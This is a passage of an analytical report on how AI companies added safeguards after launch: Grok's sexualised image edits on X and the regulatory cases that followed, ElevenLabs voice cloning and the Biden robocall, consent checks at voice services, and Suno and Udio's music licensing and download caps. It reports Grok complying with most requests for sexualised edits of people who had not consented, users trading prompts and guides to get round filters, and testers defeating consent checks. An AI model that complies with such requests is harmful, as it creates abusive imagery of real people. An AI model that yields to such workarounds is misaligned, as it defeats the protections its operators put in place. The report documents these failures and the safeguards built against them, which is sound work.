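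AI Forensics objects to using "intimate images" as the category. It gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which may humiliate her as much as one that puts her in a bikini, though most legal definitions of intimate images would not cover it. A rule requiring consent would cover both edits, but a filter can't detect from a photograph whether the person consented. It can only block certain types of edit or block all edits to photographs of real people. Blocking all edits would also stop someone from fixing the background of a family picture.

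The filter or another restriction reduced the output on X. According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall came before X announced the filter. X may have started filtering earlier, or the paywall may have changed who used Grok and what they asked for. Because both changes came within a week, the figures can't separate their effects. Still, such a large fall within days of the first restriction suggests that X could have achieved most of the reduction by restricting Grok from the start.

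X also announced a block in countries where such images are illegal. A country block estimates where a user is, usually from their internet address, and refuses the request if that country is on a list. The estimate can be wrong, since an internet address only shows where a connection appears to come from. The bigger weakness is that the block depends on where the person making the picture is. A man in a country without such a law can edit a photograph of a woman in a country that has one, and the block won't stop him. The company also has to decide which countries' laws apply, and it has an interest in keeping the list short.

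All of these measures applied to Grok on X. Grok's separate app and website did not get the same limits, and Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content there in private. This was possible because several products can send requests to the same model, and a filter in front of one product checks only the requests that arrive through it. xAI ran all of these products as hosted services, so it could have filtered each one, but it chose to filter Grok on X, where the pictures were public.

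That choice helped somewhat, because pictures made in private don't automatically appear under the victim's post. But users could still make them and post them elsewhere. AI Forensics also suspects a legal reason. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It covers X but, in AI Forensics' view, does not currently cover the separate app and website. If so, a company can satisfy the law by moving the same function to a service the law doesn't cover.

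### Tests after the curbs

Several groups checked whether the January restrictions worked. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and reported that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, including fakes of political figures and pictures of people who might be minors. According to Euronews (2026), it did the analysis on 19 January, five days after X's announcement. AI Forensics did not explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so the result shouldn't be read as the share of all Grok use, but it does show that the material was still easy to find.

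The most informative test is in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, because it used requests that a filter should have refused. Nine reporters asked Grok for sexualised edits of people and told it that the subjects did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in a second round. Rival systems refused requests of this kind.

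The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the difference could easily be chance. The reporters also wrote the prompts, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users succeeded. The comparison with rivals is more useful because it suggests that the technology to refuse such requests existed in January 2026 and that other companies were using it. Subtle wording is also unlikely to explain the failures, since the requests mentioned the lack of consent that made the edits abusive.

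Later checks were less thorough. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual fakes of celebrities, and of one elected American official, still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the links after Wired's report. This shows that xAI was relying on journalists to find material on its own site, though old pictures that stay online don't prove that Grok could still make new ones in June.

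In November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia alleged in lawsuits that Grok could still make such images and even gave users advice on getting past its limits. The lawsuits draw heavily on press investigations, and no court has tested their claims yet.

### X's account

X answered the two lawsuits with a long statement. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, describes it as much more serious in tone than Musk's early reactions. X said that people who tried to make sexual images of children with Grok had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards. It said it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections, and that these are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. In July, xAI had sued a user it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

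Some users did work around the limits, and Virginia itself complains that users openly traded prompts for this purpose. But workarounds don't explain the first weeks, when AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough. X's January rule covered revealing clothing, whereas a promise about "explicit" images could leave out many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

Whether X acted "promptly" is a matter of judgement. It announced the filter sixteen days after the editing feature launched, which is quick for a large company changing a product but slow for someone whose picture is spreading. X's claim would be more persuasive if it had used those days to learn something, but the requests in the last week of December were already very blunt.

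xAI's cooperation with the police also has a hole in it. The company reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house for such tips, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Harrison Dupré, the center has said that more than 90% of xAI's tips were useless because they lacked key information. If the company's answer is that the police should pursue the users, it has to give the police enough to find them.

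### Investigations, lawsuits and decisions

Governments responded within days, but most of them started investigations, which take a long time to finish.

| Authority | Main steps | Decision about Grok by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok by 12 January | Yes, temporary blocks |
| Ofcom (United Kingdom) | Opened a case against X on 12 January; narrowed it in October | None |
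| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its Grok records; opened an investigation | None |
| California | Announced an investigation on 14 January; sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later | None reported |
| Oregon and Virginia | Sued on 23 November | None; the cases have just begun |

Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off access quickly because they didn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law over a long period. A national block also stops harmless uses and can't protect Indonesians or Malaysians from edits that people make elsewhere, but it gives a government something to bargain with. According to OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, safety measures later led governments to lift some bans.

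Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of illegal material, including intimate images of people who had not consented. The case was still open when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 14 October. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could see pornography on X, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it at once. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's access, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision, but planned another update before the end of the year.

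In a cease-and-desist letter of 16 January, California demanded that xAI immediately stop making and distributing the images, and gave it five days to explain what it was doing. Such a letter is a prosecutor's warning, and the investigation has yet to settle whether xAI complied. That month, attorneys general from several other states also wrote to xAI jointly. In a statement, the Illinois Attorney General acknowledged that the company's limited measures appeared to have reduced the volume of images, but asked for assurances that the measures would last.

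Oregon and Virginia were the first states to sue SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). They rely on consumer protection laws, so the argument is about what the companies told the public rather than who made each picture. Virginia argues that X's January statements about its new restrictions were false or misleading because the app and website still allowed the same edits. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and both states want the companies to give up illegal profits. This approach seems shrewd because the gap between the interfaces is well documented and the states don't have to identify the victim of every image. Before the states sued, SpaceX had put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing, Clubic reported in June.

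The French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and prosecutors there have also raised a suspicion about Musk's motive. On 8 January, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's later investigation is separate from the €120 million fine it imposed on X in late 2025, which concerned other matters, including misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, so the Commission can expect a fight over any decision about Grok.

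The Commission's case depends partly on whether Grok counts as part of X. X has published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act. None named Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle studied how the companies and products fit together and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If the Commission agrees, X should have assessed Grok before the scandal, and platforms could no longer leave connected products out of their reports. If it adopts the narrower reading that AI Forensics describes, the law would cover the Grok account on X but not the app and website, which X's own filter also left out in January.

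## Voice cloning: checking identity and consent after launch

X's filter could not tell from a photograph whether the person in it had agreed to an edit. A voice-cloning company can check consent more easily, by asking the speaker to say something and comparing that recording with the voice the user wants to copy. ElevenLabs, a speech company, opened its cloning tool to the public in 2023 without this check. Most of the checks it added later cover other things, such as who is paying or whether the voice belongs to somebody famous.

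### The open beta and the paywall

ElevenLabs released a test version of its voice-cloning tool on 23 January 2023. Users could, free and anonymously, upload a clean recording of someone speaking for a little over a minute and type text for the copied voice to read. By the next weekend, posters on the message board 4chan were sharing the results. Vice found an imitation of the actor Emma Watson reading from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and one of the commentator Ben Shapiro making racist remarks about a member of Congress. According to Lajka's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023), somebody also used the tool to make President Joe Biden appear to announce a nuclear attack on Russia.

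On Monday 30 January, ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and said it might require payment details or full identification, or check every cloning request by hand. It chose the mildest of these options. By 1 February, it had announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, and that it would ban abusive accounts and launch a tool for detecting AI-generated audio (Tech Newsday, *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*, 2023).

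The company announced a payment rule in two days, so it could have launched with one. The misuse was also easy to predict. Gizmodo's *AI Voice Simulator Easily Abused to Deepfake Celebrities Spouting Racism and Homophobia* pointed out that people had already used image generators to make fake pornography of celebrities, and that Microsoft was withholding VALL-E, a similar voice system.

Like X's later paywall, the rule let the company find out who was paying, or at least whose card it was, but not whether the person being copied had agreed. It probably put off people who only wanted a free joke, and it made tracing more useful. ElevenLabs had said in its Monday posts that it could trace any clip to a specific user, but before the rule that user might have been an anonymous account with no name or card attached.

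Tracing relies on a record of which account generated which audio, so it helps only after a clip has surfaced and somebody has complained. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Lajka that by then "the damage is done". Lajka's other objection was that free, open-source cloning software already existed. The Associated Press used one free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. Someone blocked by ElevenLabs could therefore go elsewhere, though in early 2023 many people might not have known where to look.

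### The Biden robocall

Almost a year after the paywall, ElevenLabs' software was used to make the best-known voice fake so far. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reconstructs the events in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). A political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script, including the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. He emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, who sent back two versions of the audio about an hour and a quarter later for a fee of $150. By 7:12 p.m. on 21 January, a calling company had made 9,581 calls.

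By then ElevenLabs had released the detection tool it had promised, a speech classifier that estimates how likely it is that a clip came from ElevenLabs. It has been open to the public since June 2023. After Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, cleaned up a recording of the call, the classifier returned an 84% match, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. Voters who answered the phone that Sunday could not have run the test before listening, but a high score helps an investigator who has the recording and already suspects ElevenLabs. A low score proves much less, because the clip may be too noisy or may have been made with another company's software.

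In February 2024 ElevenLabs added the first measure that checked whose voice a user was copying. Its "no-go voices" safeguard is designed to detect and block attempts to clone a listed person's voice. ElevenLabs' terms already forbade harmful impersonation, but the terms alone could not stop users who ignored them. The first list covered presidential and prime ministerial candidates in the United States and Britain, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott’s AI voice speaking*.

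The list has grown. Before the American election that November, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) described it as covering hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. In April 2026 the help page *What are No-Go Voices?* still described the block as applying to political figures, including those in American and British elections. By September ElevenLabs had changed this to "prominent public figures", though it may only have been updating the description to match what the software already blocked.

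Such a list can't protect private people, however long it gets. Police and banks worry about scam calls from a "grandchild" in trouble, and no company will have the real grandchild's voice on file. ElevenLabs' list shares this limit with OpenAI's blocks on dead celebrities.

A block at one company also does little if its competitors have none. OPB's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (May 2024) reported on a test by CCDH, the group that later counted Grok's images. Speechify, an ElevenLabs rival, prohibited cloning without consent but seemed to have no way to enforce the rule, and PlayHT, another rival, had no such rule. CCDH's researchers found every clip they heard from these two services plausible. ElevenLabs replied that it was blocking the voices most at risk, that there was more to do, and that it hoped competitors would follow.

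### The ruling and the penalties

On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the FCC released its *Declaratory Ruling* (2024) on AI voices, confirming that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's existing restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also apply to voices made with AI. AI robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although many headlines announced that the FCC had made them illegal. The FCC had opened a proceeding on the subject in 2023, so the Biden call probably did more to speed up the ruling than to cause it.

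The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number in order to defraud or cause harm. Kramer had deliberately used a number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. The FCC noted that a call's content doesn't determine whether it breaks this law, although a cloned voice can be further evidence of intent. So Kramer could have received the same kind of fine for using a human impressionist.

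Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, had wrongly vouched for the caller's number. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty but settled for $1 million, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The FCC (2024) also required Lingo to adopt a compliance plan.

The League of Women Voters and individual New Hampshire voters also sued, and every defendant except Kramer settled. Kramer did not appear, so in November 2025 a federal court ordered him by default to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Five months earlier, a New Hampshire jury had acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He testified that he had meant the call as a warning about AI, and argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not approved it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, as of December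 2025, he was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC.

The largest sum anyone agreed to pay came from the phone company. Neither the FCC's penalties nor the League's lawsuit targeted ElevenLabs, because the laws they used regulate calls and voting and don't address the company whose software made the recording. Laws protecting a person's voice, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, take another approach. The case gave phone companies a good reason to check numbers but gave voice companies little legal reason to check consent.

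### Testing the consent checks

In March 2025, the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an independent assessment of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product from existing audio, much as a scammer might use a video from social media.

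Four of the six voice cloning products Consumer Reports tested (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) let researchers clone a voice after they ticked a box or made a similar statement that they had the right to do so, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI asked for audio recorded in real time, but the researchers got past this easily. Descript asked for a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami described as somewhat effective and difficult to fake, though Consumer Reports found a way round it too.

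The assessment tested one voice on six products, which is too small a sample to provide a failure rate. But one attempt per product is nearly enough to show whether it asks for any proof at all. ElevenLabs failed that check two years after the 4chan clips and more than a year after the Biden call. It charged only $5 for cloning, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom it's me voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection*. In its reply, ElevenLabs listed customer screening, blocked voices and a "voice CAPTCHA", which requires the user to speak. It presumably used the CAPTCHA for a more expensive type of clone, since the researchers only had to tick a box.

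A ticked consent box records only the user's word that they have permission. That record may help the company later, because a user who lied has broken the terms, but it gives the person whose voice is cloned no say. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* found a mismatch between the terms and the product at Lovo, which two voice actors are suing over the use of their voices. Lovo's terms required written consent from every identifiable speaker, but the product only asked users to confirm that they had the necessary rights.

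A spoken consent check first compares the words in a new recording with a required phrase, then compares the voice with the sample the user wants to clone. If both match, the company has good evidence that the owner of the voice said those words. The match is weaker evidence that the owner is present, and it doesn't rule out that someone pressured or tricked them. A changing phrase, like the one in Meta's Audiobox demo, is harder to fake, but a fixed sentence can state exactly what the speaker is agreeing to.

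The check also excludes some people with a good reason to clone a voice. During OpenAI's preview of Voice Engine, doctors used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. She could hardly have passed a strict reading test. ElevenLabs also lists restoring lost voices among its main uses. Such cases justify having staff handle these requests individually, but not waiving the check for everyone else.

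### What the services require in late 2026

Late in 2026, the companies still differ most in whether the speaker has to take part.

| Service | What the user needs before cloning | Does the speaker take part? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs, ordinary clone | Payment and contact details, a statement of permission, and a voice that is not on the blocked list | ElevenLabs has announced no such check |
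| ElevenLabs, professional clone | A "technological verification" as well | Yes, as far as its public description goes |
| OpenAI, clone from a recording | Approval as an eligible customer and a recorded consent phrase | Yes, and the voices must match |
| HeyGen | Verified consent from the person | Yes, and they can have the voice removed at any time |
| Alania-2, instant clone | A statement of consent, which the company stores with the voice | No |
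| Alania-2, professional clone | A live reading and a match with the speaker's voice | Yes |

The ElevenLabs rows combine the company's *Safety*, as of late November, with its earlier accounts and Consumer Reports' findings. HeyGen makes videos with synthetic presenters, and *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes its policy. Alania-2 is a Turkish speech system whose developers are unusually frank about its gaps. *Alania-2* (2026) acknowledges that the user's word is the only safeguard against misuse of an instant clone, that the system does not yet watermark its audio, and that it has no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent.

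ElevenLabs and Alania-2 both verify the speaker for their better product and trust the user for the quick one. This makes commercial sense, since a customer commissioning a high-quality voice will put up with a delay and one trying out the service may not. But it is backwards as protection against fraud. A scammer who needs thirty seconds of speech over a phone line can use the quick product, because the line hides many of its flaws. ElevenLabs writes that it wants the most friction for bad actors and a "seamless experience" for legitimate users, but a service can't treat the two groups differently until it can tell them apart.

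Newer independent tests of the consent checks themselves are scarce. *VIPBench* (2026), a study of how listeners judge cloned voices, used public recordings to clone the voices of 100 American English-speaking public figures. An ethics board approved the protocol, and all but a small subset of the voices were cloned through one commercial system. This wasn't a test of safeguards, because the researchers may have had an arrangement with the provider and not every public figure is on a blocked list. Still, it shows that a commercial service could clone the voices of well-known people without each of them taking part.

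ElevenLabs has meanwhile invested in ways to identify its audio after it is generated. By late 2024 it was embedding signed metadata in its files using the C2PA industry standard, so that a social network can recognise a clip as AI-generated. Metadata is extra information stored alongside the sound, and it is lost when someone plays the clip over the phone. In June 2026, ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID, an inaudible watermark in the sound itself (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*). A watermark is more likely to survive copying, but someone still has to check for it. ElevenLabs described 2026 as one of the first election years with expressive, natural-sounding voice AI widely available (*Strengthening and protecting elections*, 2026), so it seems hard to justify still relying on trust for the quick clone.

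### OpenAI's slower route

OpenAI had a comparable system before the 4chan weekend. It developed Voice Engine in late 2022, weeks or months before ElevenLabs opened its beta, and then released it in limited forms. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model began powering ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023. In November, developers could use it with six preset voices, which OpenAI had made from recordings of professional actors. Custom voices came only in the small partner preview of March 2024. OpenAI had also been demonstrating the prototype to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, so it could warn people about voice cloning without letting the public clone voices.

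OpenAI has loosened its restrictions slowly. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to what OpenAI now calls Custom Voices, though still only for eligible customers who go through its sales staff. By October 2026, OpenAI was offering its consent phrase in 16 languages, rejecting any departure from the script, and allowing each organisation at most 20 voices made from recordings. However, any developer using its API can create a voice from a written description, which involves no recorded speaker and so requires no consent. OpenAI tells users not to request an imitation of a named person and warns that the resulting voices may not be unique.

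This restraint changed very little about what the public could obtain. Free software could clone celebrities by February 2023, and by the time of the Consumer Reports review, a person refused by OpenAI could choose among at least four services that asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement. The magician in New Orleans made his clone without OpenAI. But OpenAI's caution kept its own system out of that market, and its consent check shows that a voice company can require proof from the speaker and still sell the product. ElevenLabs already applies some form of verification to its professional clones, so it could extend verification to the rest without inventing much.

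## Music: licences, download limits and replaced models

Consent is harder to check for a model trained on millions of songs than for voice cloning, where the company can ask the speaker to read out a sentence. The problem starts in training, before any user types a request. Suno and Udio, the two best-known music generators, turn a written description into a finished song, usually with vocals. Suno users can't directly ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*. But both companies added limits on the recordings they trained on, and on what users could do with the finished songs, only after record companies sued them.

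### What the labels alleged in 2024

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. According to *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, they asked the courts to declare that both companies had trained on their recordings without permission, to forbid it, and to award $150,000 for each recording. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, replied that the technology was "transformative" and made new songs, and that Suno had not designed it to "memorize and regurgitate" old ones. His reply used the language of fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

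The labels' first complaint against Suno named only 560 recordings, as examples, because Suno would not tell them what it had trained on. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that Suno, in its answer that year, put the total at tens of millions of recordings, presumably including the labels' own. Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube and formally admitted it in September 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. A data breach in July 2026 showed that Suno had also collected songs and lyrics from the streaming service Deezer and the lyrics site Genius, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened and mainly dispute whether Suno needed permission.

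The objection was foreseeable, since Google had held back MusicLM in January 2023 partly because of the risk of misappropriating creative work. Suno and Udio may not have been able to buy licences at the start. Record companies had little reason to license their catalogues to unknown startups, and the lawsuits may have made a deal possible. But either company could have limited downloads from the first day without a licence.

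### Udio closes, Suno stays open

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and the two agreed to build a licensed service. Udio then disabled all downloads. Warner settled in November, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the music publisher Kobalt have also signed licences with Udio. Sony has not settled, and in July 2026 it sued Udio a second time, over 30,117 more recordings (Music Business Worldwide, *Sony Music sues Udio again*).

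The industry calls Udio's new arrangement a "walled garden", meaning users can make and play songs inside the service but can't take them out. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) adds that Udio won Universal over by promising to replace its general song generator with one for remixing tracks by artists who have agreed to take part.

Warner agreed to different terms with Suno in late November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and withdraw the old ones, limit downloads, and let artists and songwriters decide whether new AI songs could use their names, voices, likenesses and compositions. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*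 (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that the financial terms are not publicly known.

Suno still lets paying users download songs and release them. Its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens". Suno also plans to offer artist remixes while keeping its general generator, and Complete Music Update suggests this is why Universal is still suing. Universal's and Sony's licensing talks with Suno have reportedly stalled.

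The difference affects what each company can fix later. Udio can delete an infringing song from its own computers, and few copies should exist elsewhere. Suno can't delete a file from a user's laptop or take a song down from Spotify on its own. But Udio's closed service is much harder on people who wanted to release their music, and it doesn't suit songwriters who use a generator for demos, because they need the files. When Udio announced the service, some observers doubted that anyone would want it.

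### What Suno's limits are for

Suno announced its download limits on 10 August 2026 and applied them from 3 September.

| Plan | Before | From 3 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 50 credits a day for making songs | Seven downloads in total, for personal use only |
| Pro, $8–10 a month | 2,500 credits a month, unlimited downloads | 20 downloads a month, commercial use allowed |
| Premier, $24–30 a month | 10,000 credits a month, unlimited downloads | 60 downloads a month, commercial use allowed; no limit from Suno Studio |

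The prices and old allowances come from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno Studio is a tool for editing the separate parts of a song. Each song counts once toward the limit, no matter how many times or in how many formats the user downloads it, and unused downloads expire at the end of the month. Users can still play and share songs on Suno without limit.

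Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) explains the monthly caps as a way to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". Some people generate large numbers of tracks, upload them to streaming services and collect royalties by faking plays. An artists' rights coalition had called Suno a "fraud-fodder factory" for this reason. A cap on volume is a sensible response, because fake plays are easier to hide when spread over many songs.

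But fraud is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suno and Warner announced monthly caps in November 2025 as part of their settlement, nine months before Suno cited fraud as a reason. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* interprets the caps as a control that licensing agreements require. The caps benefit record companies even without fraud, because fewer generated songs reach the services where their artists compete for listeners.

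The exceptions also make the cap less effective against fraud. Subscribers can buy more downloads, and Premier subscribers can download without limit from Studio. Whether the cap stops a fraudster therefore depends on the price of extra downloads, which Suno had not published by mid-October, according to Mubert, a rival music generator.

The free plan's limit is instead meant to let people try the product while keeping their songs off the market. Under the Warner announcement, free users were to get no downloads, so the seven they now have are a small concession. Suno had already restricted free songs to non-commercial use, and subscribing later doesn't change the licence for songs already made (Music In Africa, *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*). Even a subscriber now has to use a download on a song before releasing or selling it.

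Suno's new terms also forbid users to record a song as it plays or to use a stream ripper, software that saves streamed audio as a file. Without this rule the download cap would mean little, since anyone can record what a computer plays. Suno has not explained how it would enforce the rule. The rule is a little awkward because Suno admits using a similar tool to take training audio from YouTube.

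Detection may depend on the markers that the terms allow Suno to put in its songs. These can be a watermark, metadata or a fingerprint (a compact description of the sound that software can look up in a database), and they may record which plan produced a song and whether the user had a permitted download. A distributor that could read them could reject a song recorded from the stream. As with ElevenLabs' watermark, somebody would still have to check for the markers. Suno would have needed some form of marking anyway, since the European Union's AI Act required it of existing services by 2 December 2026.

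Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* confirms that the limits apply to songs made before September. Some of the people who made those songs had paid for a year on the understanding that downloads were unlimited, and Suno tells them they can cancel. Studios had complained that Sora's opt-out rule left them to deal with the consequences of someone else's decision, and Suno's annual subscribers could make a similar complaint about the caps.

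### New models for old

On 9 September 2026, Suno launched its v6 models and retired the old ones. Of the three new models, v6 is for paying subscribers, v6-wild is less predictable, and v6-mini is smaller and open to everyone. None of the video, image or voice companies had announced anything comparable. OpenAI and ByteDance had relied on guardrails, whereas Suno replaced its models, which it could do because it runs a hosted service.

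Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, said that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. He said that Suno used licensed music, user data and what the team had learned, and that the data included nothing from Universal or Sony. Warner chose which of its recordings to provide. Around the launch, Suno was still adding music from two newer partners, BMG and the distributor Believe. Suno's chief executive adds in *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) that the company now screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use.

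Universal and Sony say that licensed training data does not fully answer the 2024 lawsuit, and they sued Suno again nine days after the launch.

### The argument over what v6 inherited

The labels accuse Suno of knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. If the new model trains on enough of the older model's songs, it can pick up much of what the older model learned from the original recordings without using those recordings itself. In their complaint, the labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" and argue that training on an infringing model's output only hides the infringement.

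Suno called the claims fundamentally flawed in fact and law. It said it had trained v6 on content its partners had licensed, on interactions including its community's contributions and preference signals, and on its team's learnings. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, goes too far in concluding that Suno doesn't deny the conduct and only disputes that it was illegal, because Suno disputed the facts as well. But "contributions" is vague, and the labels' case depends a lot on what it covers.

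If Suno trained v6 on songs that users had generated with the old models, the labels have a strong point, because those songs would carry the old models' style and sound into the new one. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said in a podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. Suno's terms also give it a perpetual licence to use generated songs to improve its models, which shows that it had users' permission but not that it used the songs this way. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data consists of preferences, not audio that users uploaded. But a song that Suno generated isn't an upload, so the labels could be right even if that statement is true.

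Preference data is more weakly linked to the labels' recordings. Suno makes two versions of a song for each request and records which one the user prefers. This data contains no part of any label's recording, but the old models produced both versions, so Suno was learning which features of those models' output to keep.

What the team learned is even weaker evidence of infringement. An engineer can't unlearn a better design found while working on an old model, and copyright doesn't normally protect that kind of knowledge. If that knowledge were enough to make v6 unlawful, Suno could probably never make a lawful model, however much it paid for the music.

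The new lawsuit covers 60,202 recordings that the labels found in Suno's training data during the 2024 case. They first tried to add 61,026 works to that case, but the judge refused in August and suggested a separate one. The figure therefore concerns the old models and can't measure how much of the music reached v6. It explains the size of the claim, which could in theory reach $9 billion.

A technical test would be more useful than either side's description. Someone could run the continuation test that Google's researchers used on MusicLM on v6, with Universal and Sony recordings that none of Suno's partners had licensed. If v6 continued them closely, Suno would have to explain why. A clean result would help Suno but wouldn't settle the question, because a model can inherit a general ability from an older one without being able to reproduce any song.

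### Does a new model undo the first launch?

Now that the models have been replaced, nobody can use the old ones to make new songs, and the rightsholders who signed get a share of the revenue. A filter on the old models would have done neither. But users can still have v6 extend, remix or cover songs they made with the old models, so some of the earlier material still ends up in new songs.

Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be better than its predecessors without Universal's and Sony's recordings. Brody answered that much of the improvement comes from research, design and tuning to people's preferences, not from the training data. If he is right, Suno has a good reply to the charge that it still depends on the labels' music, but a good part of v6's quality also came from running the earlier service. A competitor that had waited for licences before launching would have had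 no user choices to learn from.

If the problem with Suno's first launch was that the company kept making songs with a model trained on unlicensed recordings, a properly licensed v6 stops that. But v6 can't take away any advantage Suno gained over companies that asked for licences first, though payment could make up for some of it. Nor is v6 a defence to the copying claims the labels brought in 2024, because that copying has already happened.

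### What has changed since

Suno announced the caps more than three weeks before they took effect, and subscribers could download as much as they liked in the meantime. The caps then applied to every song still on Suno, but not to files users had already saved. People who had downloaded songs on a paid plan can still use them commercially.

There isn't yet good evidence on whether the limits have reduced streaming fraud. In their September complaint, the labels cite a report from Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily new uploads in July 2026. That figure predates the caps, covers music from every generator, and measures uploads rather than plays or fraudulent royalties. Comparable figures for the months after September would be more informative, although Suno's caps would be only one of several influences on them.

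Distributors have changed course more visibly. Independent artists mostly reach Spotify and similar services through companies such as Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore. In April 2026, Believe blocked the distribution of music made with Suno. Believe and TuneCore called Suno a "pirate studio", according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Faces Legal Battle and Industry Backlash While Launching Restrictive Artist Incubator* (2026). On 8 September, Believe announced a partnership with Suno. It said that artists who consent would be paid, and it listed the download limits among their protections.

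Suno had a strong reason to win Believe over, since the right to sell a song is worth little if distributors won't carry it. The reversal suggests that the restrictions helped Suno regain access to the market, though the payments may have mattered more.

The available business figures mostly describe the period before the limits:

- In November 2025, Suno raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion, days before the Warner settlement.
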